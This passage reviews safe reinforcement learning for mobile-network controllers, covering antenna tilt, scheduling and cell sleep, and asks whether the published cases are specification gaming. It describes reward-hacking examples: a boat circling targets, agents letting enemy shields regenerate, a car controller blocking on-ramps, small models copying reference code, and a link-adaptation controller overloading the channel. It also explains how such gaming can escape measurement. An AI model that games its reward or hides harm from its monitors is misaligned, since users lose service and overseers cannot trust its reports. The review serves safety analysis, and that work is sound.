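Restoring an earlier setting, such as an antenna's tilt, does not recover calls that dropped after the change. It also won't return the network to its earlier state if a load-balancing program has adjusted cell offsets in the meantime.

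### Staying close to a trusted policy

In their safe-learning simulation, Vannella and colleagues at Ericsson and KTH start from a baseline policy that operators already trust. They use a method from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017). The new controller learns only from records of the baseline's actions and may depart from the baseline only where there are enough records.

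The method addresses a common fault in offline learning. In Laroche and colleagues' tests on a simulated grid, ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. The baseline had tried some actions only once or twice, so a lucky result could make a bad action look good.

Baseline bootstrapping counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can give all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

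Suppose in a certain state the baseline leaves the tilt alone 80 percent of the time, tilts down 15 percent and tilts up 5 percent. The records contain 160, 30 and 10 examples of these actions, and the threshold is 20 examples. Tilting up has too few examples to judge, so the new policy keeps its probability at 5 percent. If tilting down has a higher estimated value than leaving the tilt alone, the new policy tilts down the other 95 percent of the time. A threshold of zero removes the restriction, while a very high threshold makes the new policy copy the baseline.

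The four inputs of the tilt controller vary continuously, so the same state almost never occurs twice. The method of Laroche and colleagues therefore counts similar states. Each record of the same action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance is more than 1. Vannella and colleagues print a formula that adds the distances instead. With 100 records at a distance of 0.1, the original method gives a count of 90 and the printed formula gives 10. At a distance of 0.9, the original method gives 10 and the printed formula gives 90. This may be only a printing error, but software that used the printed formula would restrict the controller in familiar states and leave it free in unfamiliar ones.

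Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy's expected total reward is at least the baseline's minus a margin. The margin shrinks as the threshold rises, but it can still be very large at practical thresholds. With a threshold of 100, the tilt study's discount factor of 0.9 and a confidence level of 95 percent, the formula would allow a loss of more than 20 times the largest total reward the controller could earn, even if each of the four inputs had only two possible values. The evidence that the tilt controller is safe therefore has to come from tests.

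### Results of the safe tilt study

Vannella and colleagues used two baselines, a rule-based policy already in use on a real network and the DQN controller with its training stopped early, after 500 steps. Each baseline generated 500 records in the simulator. They trained new policies on between 25 and 500 of these records, with thresholds from 5 to 300, and repeated each experiment 20 times. In each test, they reset the antennas to random tilts 25 times and gave the policy 20 steps after each reset.

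The table gives the rewards with 100 records. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Average | Average of the worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tilting | −0.562 | −0.649 | −0.681 |
| Partly trained DQN | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
| Improved from the DQN | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
| Rule-based | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| Improved from the rules | −0.151 | −0.224 | 0.295 as printed |
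| Best found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

The new policy that started from the rules achieved 87.2 percent of the possible improvement in average reward. Both new policies outperformed their baselines with as few as 50 records.

The printed worst-cell figure of 0.295 is almost certainly missing a minus sign, because the worst cell cannot have a higher reward than the average cell. The threshold is also uncertain, because the table's caption gives 100 while the text attributes the 87.2 percent to a threshold of 10. A threshold of 10 is more plausible, since with only 100 records a threshold of 100 would make almost every action too rare to change.

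The rule-based policy counted as safe because operators already used it. Its average was much better than the partly trained DQN's, but its worst cell did worse, at −0.626 against −0.527. A new policy that stays close to the rules may inherit this weakness. If the missing minus sign is the only error in the reported figure, the improved policy raised the worst cell to −0.295. But Vannella and colleagues found its worst-cell results very unstable when they varied the threshold, possibly because the rules nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the data contain few examples of the alternatives.

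### Improvement according to the reward

The printed reward, log(1 + coverage² + capacity² + quality²), would favour lopsided results if high scores meant good service. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would give a reward of 0.97, while scores of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.6, with the same sum, would give only 0.79. A controller could then improve on its baseline reward by letting one of the three scores fall sharply.

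The printed formula cannot produce the negative rewards in the table, so the group probably used a version with a minus sign, which favours balance. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) prints that version and defines the three KPIs as risks, so a high score means poor service. That paper shares some authors with the group's paper and uses almost the same simulation set-up.

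Aumayr and colleagues also found that tilting the antennas did not affect the capacity KPI in any of their experiments, so a controller in that simulator could improve its reward only through coverage and quality.

With either sign, the guarantee covers only improvement in the reward. In the earlier example of ten users, average throughput rose by 14 percent while the slowest user fell from 2 to 0.5 Mbps. If the reward were average throughput, this change would count as a safe improvement under baseline bootstrapping, and more data would only increase confidence in it.

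The tests in the safe tilt study also cannot expose a fault in the reward, because the average, the worst 5 percent of runs and the worst cell are all calculated from it. Vannella and colleagues suggest throughput, packet loss and SINR as alternative measures for future work. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note more generally that baseline bootstrapping assumes the baseline is safe and does not limit how unsafe the new policy may be.

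### Constraints in place of penalty weights

A designer can protect slow users with a penalty or a constraint. Suppose the operator wants a 5th-percentile throughput of at least 2 Mbps. With a penalty, the reward is the average throughput minus a weight times the shortfall below 2 Mbps.

| Setting | Average | 5th percentile | Reward, weight 2 | Reward, weight 5 | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
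| A | 20 Mbps | 2.0 Mbps | 20 | **20** | Yes |
| B | 22 Mbps | 1.5 Mbps | 21 | 19.5 | No |
| C | 26 Mbps | 0.5 Mbps | **23** | 18.5 | No |

With a weight of 2, the controller picks C and the slow users lose three-quarters of their throughput. With a weight of 5, it picks A. If more people gather near the mast, C's average might rise to 32 Mbps with nothing else changing. C would then score 24.5 even with a weight of 5, so the controller would pick C and the slow users would again lose three-quarters of their throughput. A constraint rules out B and C no matter how much the other users would gain.

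A constraint that keeps 5th-percentile throughput at or above 2 Mbps gives no reward for raising it to 4 Mbps, and it does not protect users below that percentile. The designer also has to decide in advance what the controller should do if a crowd makes 2 Mbps impossible under every setting. A penalty for falling short of 2 Mbps would still favour the setting with the smallest shortfall, other things being equal.

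In practice, the two differ less than they seem to. Many algorithms enforce a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training raises while the controller breaks the limit. In the example, a weight just above 4 is enough at first, but it has to exceed 8 after the crowd moves. A controller trained under the old conditions could therefore break the limit until it is retrained. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) compares multipliers that change after each training episode with "virtual queues", which change in every time slot. If a cell uses most of its hourly handover allowance in ten minutes, a virtual queue immediately penalizes further handovers more heavily.

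Many constraints apply only to averages. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) limits the expected delay while a controller saves energy. If the delay is 20 milliseconds for 95 percent of the time and 600 milliseconds for the rest, the average is 49 milliseconds, which meets a limit of 50. Even with the constraints, the designer has to choose the weights for energy efficiency, service and switching in the method's reward.

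An average can also hide differences between users. *LOLLA* limits the average failure rate in link adaptation and, like Ericsson's reward, penalizes failures equally for all users. Its controller therefore has an incentive to accept more failures where the signal is strong and fewer where it is weak. This pattern may suit users at the cell edge, but it depends on the reward. A controller trained with a different reward could meet the same average limit by concentrating failures on those users.

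*Kairos* (2025), a method for putting radio units to sleep, constrains a quantile instead. In the delay example, the 99th percentile is 600 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond limit on it would catch the problem. For throughput, the designer would choose a low quantile. The quantile is taken over the outcomes the controller predicts, so it mainly guards against moments of poor service. If the constrained measure is an average over users, someone in a basement could still have poor service all the time.

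### Logical rules that block actions

A shield is software that sits between the controller and the network and blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield for antenna tilt in an Ericsson simulation with 21 cells. An engineer chooses a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen. The software builds a simplified model of the network from the controller's training records and searches it for sequences of events that break the rule. It then blocks any action with a 10 percent chance of leading to such a sequence.

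With one rule, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76 to 81.6 percent, so nearly a fifth were still unsafe. In another comparison, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. Engineers could block more actions by lowering the 10 percent tolerance, but this would give the controller less freedom.

The total reward rose by 68.5 percent, from 24,704 to 41,622.5. This increase is hard to interpret because the reward printed in the study has a minus sign and could never have a positive total. The safe tilt study has the opposite mismatch.

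Rules of this kind keep safety separate from the reward, so they can block a harmful action that the reward favours. But engineers can also misspecify a rule. Nikou and colleagues describe one of their rules as requiring that an antenna "never overshoots", meaning that its signal never reaches too far into other cells. The printed formula requires only that overshooting is not high in at least one step, so an antenna that overshot in 99 steps out of 100 would satisfy it. Another rule is meant to prevent SINR, coverage and quality from all degrading together, but its formula is much stricter and requires all three to be good all the time.

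When a rule was impossible to satisfy, Nikou and colleagues relaxed it by trial and error until the software found a safe sequence. A person has to decide which protection to weaken, because the software cannot make that judgment. The rules also refer to KPIs for a whole cell, so they won't block an action that harms a few users while coverage stays "high".

The model behind a shield can be wrong too, especially about actions the controller has rarely tried. Galesloot and colleagues account for this by assuming the worst case that is plausible given the data. If an action has never led to an unsafe state in 50 attempts, their formula gives a maximum risk of about 28 percent at a 99.9 percent confidence level, so a shield with a 20 percent limit would block the action. After 500 safe attempts, the maximum falls to about 9 percent and the shield would allow the action.

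They tested this shield on four small simulated problems outside radio, including a maze based on the game Pac-Man. In the maze, the worst 1 percent of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. In a task on a frozen lake, however, controllers with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The method also requires engineers to list the unsafe states in advance, and that list would not include a coverage hole that no phone reports.

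### Measures kept out of the reward

The most direct way to detect a wrong reward is to monitor something the reward does not include. If the reward is average throughput, engineers can monitor 5th-percentile throughput, failed connection attempts, performance in neighbouring cells and customer complaints. A reward that rises while these measures get worse is a strong sign of misspecification. *T-Mobile US on translating AI into customer experience* (Kinney, 2026) reports a similar view from T-Mobile US executive Ankur Kapoor, who considers automation strategically meaningful only when its impact reaches the customer.

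A held-out measure has to use different data from the reward as well as a different formula. When a coverage hole opens, the users in it can drop out of the data (missing-user bias), so the 5th percentile and the average may both rise. Phone logs and drive tests are more independent sources.

Engineers also have to limit how many measures can trigger an alarm. If they monitor 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

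Held-out measures can become less reliable with repeated use. If engineers try many versions of the reward and keep the one with the best 5th percentile, they are effectively optimizing the 5th percentile and need another measure to check the result.

### Staged rollout and rollback

Before letting a controller change the network, operators can run it in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements and proposes changes that nobody carries out. Lu and colleagues suggest this as one way to adjust a controller after simulation. Engineers can spot strange proposals and check whether the controller handles real measurements correctly. They can't observe what the changes would have done to users, so a plausible proposal with a harmful effect would pass this check.

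The next stage is usually a trial on a few cells, with the old settings ready to restore. A small trial protects most customers but may miss moderate harm. Suppose cell-edge throughput in each cell varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If engineers compare 20 trial cells with 20 others, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 3 percent, so a loss of 5 percent is hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 cells in each group, the typical chance difference falls to 1 percent and the loss would be clear, but the trial would expose ten times as many cells to it.

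The areas around a trial area still use the old policy, so conflicts between learned controllers in adjoining areas may appear only when the operator expands the rollout.

In simulation, Aumayr and colleagues automated the gradual transfer of control from a baseline to a reinforcement learning controller. At first, the software nearly always carries out the baseline's action. It compares the average reward over the last two episodes with the average over the two before, and if the reward has not fallen, it lowers the baseline's share of decisions by 10 percentage points. In six runs, this prevented the poor early results of an unrestricted controller, and the learning controller later outperformed the baseline.

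This handover limits a controller that has not yet learned to earn reward. If the reward is misspecified, however, a controller that found a loophole would earn more and gain control faster. The baseline's share also never increases, so an operator would need a separate rollback rule, preferably one based on measures outside the reward.

Aumayr and colleagues also tested a shield that predicts the KPIs that would follow each proposed action and picks the action with the best predicted KPIs. A predictor trained on records from a real network worked about as well as one trained on simulated data. This shield can reject a harmful action, but only if the harm affects the KPIs it predicts.

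### Human approval and practice in 2026

An engineer who reviews proposals can consider facts that no counter records, such as a hospital in the affected area or a festival next weekend. But the Malaga trial covered 127 antennas over eight rounds, or up to 1,016 changes. Checking that many at 30 seconds each would take about eight and a half hours, and 30 seconds is not long enough to work out how one tilt affects several neighbours.

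Nikou and colleagues designed an interface that shows the controller's chosen actions in blue and the blocked ones in red, and lets engineers compare results with and without the shield. They expect a commercial version to show a summary instead of every decision, which would save time but make a single harmful change easier to miss.

Operators in 2026 seem to be dividing decisions by risk. Deutsche Telekom wants its networks to become more autonomous but is keeping human approval for critical changes, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026). *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile have closed-loop systems, which act within guardrails set by people but don't need approval for each change. Neither arrangement is specific to reinforcement learning.

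Operators rarely publish what counts as a critical change, how wide the guardrails are or what triggers a rollback, although these details determine how much protection users have. If "critical" covers only changes that could take a whole cell out of service, a controller could slowly lower throughput at the edges of hundreds of cells without needing approval.

Schedulers act too fast for anyone to approve individual actions, so people can approve only a scheduler's reward, its limits and the tests it has to pass before it goes live.

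## Whether these cases are specification gaming

Many of the controllers described so far have flawed rewards, and some gave certain users worse service. Neither fact is enough to establish specification gaming. A flawed reward may do no harm, and service can get worse because traffic grew, the controller learned badly, or the operator accepted the decline.

### A four-part test

A case of specification gaming has to meet four conditions:

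1. The controller's reward rose.
2. Something the operator wanted fell.
3. Optimizing the reward caused the fall.
4. The fall was not a chosen trade-off.

The cause is usually the hardest to establish. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of AI models that handle both images and text, examines whether reinforcement learning produced the bad answers or the model already had the weakness. Bad answers were especially common where reinforcement learning had raised the reward, which suggests that the training produced them. Engineers could similarly check whether service fell most in the cells where a tilt controller's reward rose most. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole.

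### Eleven cases

The table applies the test to the main cases. "Unplanned" means that the fall was not a chosen trade-off.

| Case | Evidence | Reward rose | Something wanted fell | Optimization caused it | Unplanned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt in Malaga (Ericsson, MásMóvil) | Live network | Probably | No cell-edge figures | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be determined |
| Power and tilt in Ticino, second round (Ericsson, Swisscom) | Live network | Unknown | Throughput gain shrank from 12% to 5.5%; no coverage figures | Yes, for throughput | No, for throughput | Chosen trade-off on throughput; coverage cannot be determined |
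| Tilt without neighbour terms (Mendo) | Vendor simulation | Yes | No, it beat the rules on all three measures | – | – | Not gaming |
| Tilt with continued learning (Mendo) | Vendor simulation | No, it fell late in the test | Gain in good traffic slipped from 34.0% to 32.4% | No | Yes | Learning failure |
| Tilt with a sum-rate reward (Balevi and Andrews) | Academic simulation | Probably | No figures for neighbouring cells | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be determined |
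| Cell sleep, PPO-2 (Bordin) | Academic simulation | Not published | Throughput down 52.3% | Unknown | Partly | Cannot be determined |
| Sleep with a violation budget (Levina) | Vendor simulation | Probably | Temporary service violations | Yes | No | Chosen trade-off |
| Scheduler, PPO version (Kela) | Vendor simulation | Unknown | 5th percentile down 17.6% | Unknown | Yes | Cannot be determined |
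| Fairness-oriented scheduler (Yuan) | Academic simulation | Probably | Average rate down 11% | Yes | No | Chosen trade-off |
| Scheduler settings at AT&T Labs (Chen) | Laboratory equipment | Yes | No throughput figures | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be determined |
| Link adaptation with no failure penalty (Demirel) | Vendor simulation | Yes | Throughput below the conventional method in the single-user test | Yes | Yes, but staged | Gaming, deliberately induced |

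Only the link adaptation case meets all four conditions. It also passes the loophole check, because controllers trained with a penalty stopped overloading the channel. The case shows that a radio controller can learn to exploit a loophole, but Demirel and colleagues left this one open on purpose, so it isn't evidence of how often engineers do so by accident.

In five cases, the published results do not show whether the controller was gaming its specification. For Malaga, the sum-rate tilt study and the AT&T laboratory test, the missing evidence is about service. For PPO-2 and Nokia's PPO scheduler, service clearly got worse for some or all users, but the results do not show whether the controller was earning more reward at the time. If it was earning less, it had learned badly rather than gamed the specification.

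### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first studied specification gaming by collecting examples, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 by 2020. In one, a boat-racing program earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The group expected the problem to grow because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

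Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the examples with a formal definition. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers the expected total of the other. Suppose an operator values three antenna tilts at 0, 2 and 3 points, but the reward function scores them 0, 0 and 1. If the controller must keep to one tilt, no switch can raise the reward and lower the true value. But if it can divide its time between tilts, the two functions are hackable, because switching from the middle tilt to an even split between the worst and the best raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the average true value from 2 to 1.5.

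Skalse and colleagues proved that this is generally true. If a controller can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random, a reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective or gives them all the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums use different weights, some small change in behaviour will nearly always raise one and lower the other.

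For a finite list of policies, however, a simplified reward that cannot be hacked usually exists. According to the original theorem, one always exists, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. With only two policies, for example, another reward can rank them the same way, which is no simplification; reverse their order, which makes it hackable; or tie them, which gives the controller nothing to learn from.

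Almost every reward in the table is hackable by this definition, so the definition cannot distinguish good rewards from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice, and they call for experiments on when hacking occurs.

Pan and colleagues ran such experiments in the same year, training controllers of different sizes on their nine misspecified rewards. The largest neural networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In several environments, larger networks earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the true one. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of slightly smaller networks.

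The true reward also fell when the group let simulated cars choose their acceleration more finely, though the training reward stayed about the same. In an Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. But greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In a version of the same game that rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points.

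### Definitions with a baseline

More recently, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the controller with a base policy, the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they write a reward. They consider a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true objective under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a controller trained on that proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

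Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on the simulated highway from Pan and colleagues' study. Under a standard model of human driving, higher average speed went with shorter commutes, so speed was a reasonable proxy. A controller trained on speed alone then blocked the on-ramps, and the true score, based on commute time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. The correlation broke down because it came from human driving, in which cars almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp. Adding a penalty for reaching situations that were rare under the base policy improved the score to −1,150.

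This definition suits radio networks because they already have a base policy, the hand-written rules. Under it, the tilt controller without neighbour terms does not count as specification gaming, because it beat the rules despite its flawed reward. The definition also explains why records from the old rules are a poor test of a reward. If those rules kept tilts between 4 and 8 degrees, average throughput may have tracked good service closely over that range and still be a poor measure of it at 14 degrees.

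Deciding whether a case is specification gaming requires the operator to say what the true objective is. Nokia's PPO scheduler beat the rule-based baseline on the geometric mean of users' throughputs but did worse on the throughput of the slowest users. This was not specification gaming if Nokia's true objective is the geometric mean, but it may have been if the objective is the throughput of the slowest users.

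Whether a case counts as hacking can also depend on which policy the controller is compared with. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compare a policy with the one just before it, and say an update induces hacking if it raises the training reward and lowers the intended one. Suppose a rule-based controller scores 100 on true service, a learned controller reaches 120, and further training raises the learned controller's reward but lowers its true score to 110. Opryshko and colleagues would count the further training as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues would not, because the learned controller is still better than the rules. An operator probably needs both comparisons: the one with the rules to decide whether to install the controller, and the one with the previous policy to decide when to stop training it.

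Researchers also disagree about how blatant the behaviour has to be. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the master list of examples, covers clear hacks and excludes merely suboptimal solutions. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* also counts under-investment in unmeasured qualities as specification gaming. A controller that gradually neglects the cell edge would meet the survey's definition but probably wouldn't belong on the list.

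### Network controllers as examples

Recent texts mention networks when they discuss reward hacking, but they don't cite a real case. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook with a chapter on communication networks, lists failure modes that include a reward that rises while service targets fail, and an average that improves while users at the edge suffer. To show the danger of averages, Bista compares two made-up policies for spreading a company's traffic over several links. The first averages 115 Mbps and the second 98, but only the second keeps delays for urgent traffic under the 6-millisecond limit.

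*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (2025) likens reward hacking to network operators announcing false internet routes to attract other people's traffic. Such attacks do happen, but they are carried out by malicious people, not learned controllers. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic optimization system that finds a bug in the routing infrastructure.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large collection of examples, and Krakovna is one of its authors. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new, about the work of more than 100 researchers. Its cases of reward hacking come mostly from games, robotics and language models, and none appears to involve a mobile network. The closest is a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm set to design an oscillator instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

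The lack of anything as dramatic in radio control has two plausible explanations. The controllers may be too weakly optimized to find exploits, or the exploits may look like ordinary poor service, so nobody measures or publishes them.

### Weak optimization

Many of these controllers have little room to find a loophole. A typical tilt controller has only three actions and often moves the beam one degree at a time. The Malaga controller made eight rounds of changes, and the AT&T Labs controller chose among five settings that the vendor had designed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the exploits a system finds depend on which behaviours it can reach and how effectively it searches. Skalse and colleagues likewise advise preventing hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting optimization. Radio engineers have done both, mainly to avoid disrupting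 service.

The best evidence comes from loopholes in the reward definitions. Dharna and colleagues describe a StarCraft II battle in which the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy shields, which regenerate. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Two radio rewards have a similar weakness. With Mendo and colleagues' tilt reward, a controller can gain reward by letting service drop and recover. With the rate-over-average reward that Nokia adapted for its scheduler, it can gain reward by keeping a user waiting. Both exploits increase reward only later, and both groups' controllers ignore future rewards, so they have no incentive to use them.

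The link adaptation controller did learn to exploit its loophole, which required no such planning ahead because overloading the channel increases the reward within a single packet. This is what one would expect if short time horizons prevent exploitation in the other designs, although a comparison of three designs is weak evidence.

Weak optimization does not fully prevent specification gaming. *Kevin* (2025) trained language models to write fast code for graphics chips, and in early experiments the smaller models often gamed the reward by copying the reference program. They could rarely write correct code, so the copies were likely the only answers that earned a reward. A weak radio controller could fail in the same way if dropping distant users from the count is much easier than improving their service. *EvalSafetyGap* is also cautious about Pan and colleagues' pattern and does not infer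 a general effect of model size from differences between language models.

Small differences between policies can also add up over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues found in a simulation of diabetes treatment that a policy could choose nearly the same insulin doses as the base policy and still drive blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Suppose an old tilt policy moves the beam up and down equally often, and a new one moves it down 60 percent of the time. The two policies look similar at any single step, but after 20 one-degree steps the new policy's beam will on average point 4 degrees lower.

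The protection may not last, because operators have good reason to want controllers that plan ahead. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management* (2025) points out that discounting itself doesn't match what operators want, since next week's service matters to them no less than today's. In an industry-grade simulator, a controller trained on the undiscounted average reward outperformed the best version of a standard discounted method by 15 percent. Gains of that size would tempt vendors to adopt longer planning horizons, and loopholes that raise reward only later would then become worth exploiting.

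### Harm that nobody measures

The other explanation is that the measurements may not reveal specification gaming. It is easy to see that a boat going in circles is not racing, but a phone that slows from 2 Mbps to 0.5 Mbps looks like a phone with a bad signal. If the phone drops off the network, the cell's averages may even improve. The companies that ran the live trials published no cell-edge figures, and most bad results would stay private because of publication bias.

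Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give this explanation a theoretical basis. They study language models trained with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They compare two worlds that have the same checker and differ only in whether any of the accepted answers are wrong. The training record has the same statistical distribution in both worlds, because the wrong answers earn the same reward that correct ones would have. Any alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds, and collecting more of the same data does not help.

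The same argument applies to a radio reward built only from a cell's own counters. When connection attempts fall after an antenna tilts down, users may have gone home, or the beam may no longer reach them. If the counters are otherwise the same in both cases, nobody can tell from the controller's training record which one happened.

Moya and colleagues also show a remedy in their language model experiment, where the checker's reward rose while correctness fell until independent checks of some answers reversed the trend. Operators can make similar checks with drive tests, phone logs and complaints. The proof therefore shows that a clean training record is not evidence of good service, but not that any network has undetected harm.

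Simulations provide some evidence against hidden harm, because a simulator can measure the service every user gets. In the tilt study by Bouton and colleagues, the slowest 10 percent of users did about as well with the coordinated controllers as with the alternatives. In link adaptation, Ericsson's controller with a moderate penalty raised throughput at every distance from the mast, and two of Nokia's three learned schedulers helped the slowest users considerably. Researchers who looked at weak users mostly found no severe harm. But these are published studies of controllers that their designers wanted to show at their best, and a simulator can leave out places, such as a basement or hillside, where a live network would fail.

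### Observations that would tell them apart

Both explanations could be true, since a weakly optimized controller can still cause small harms that nobody measures. Some rewards may also be good enough. The table lists observations that would favour one explanation over the other.

| Observation | Expected if optimization is too weak | Expected if harm goes unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Drive tests and phone logs from areas with learned controllers and similar areas with rules | About as many coverage holes in both | More holes with learned controllers |
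| Unpublished 5th-percentile figures from past trials, with lost users counted as zero | Flat or rising | Falling while the reward rose |
| Restoring the old settings in randomly chosen cells | Little change at the cell edge | Service at the cell edge recovers |
| Training on the same reward in a simulator with finer actions, longer planning and more steps | Harm appears only in the stronger controllers | Current controllers already do harm once every user counts |

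The simulator experiment is the cheapest and puts no customers at risk. Researchers would repeat Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment with a tilt or sleep reward, and would have to report the reward and the service of the weakest users side by side. If stronger controllers improved both, the reward would probably be sound over the range tested.

Field checks would have to cover many cells, because the harm may be rare. If a learned controller opened coverage holes in 2 percent of cells, a drive test of 20 randomly chosen cells would have a 67 percent chance of finding none of them. Testing 150 cells would reduce that chance to about 5 percent. Engineers would also need to test a similar number of cells under the old rules, which leave coverage holes too.
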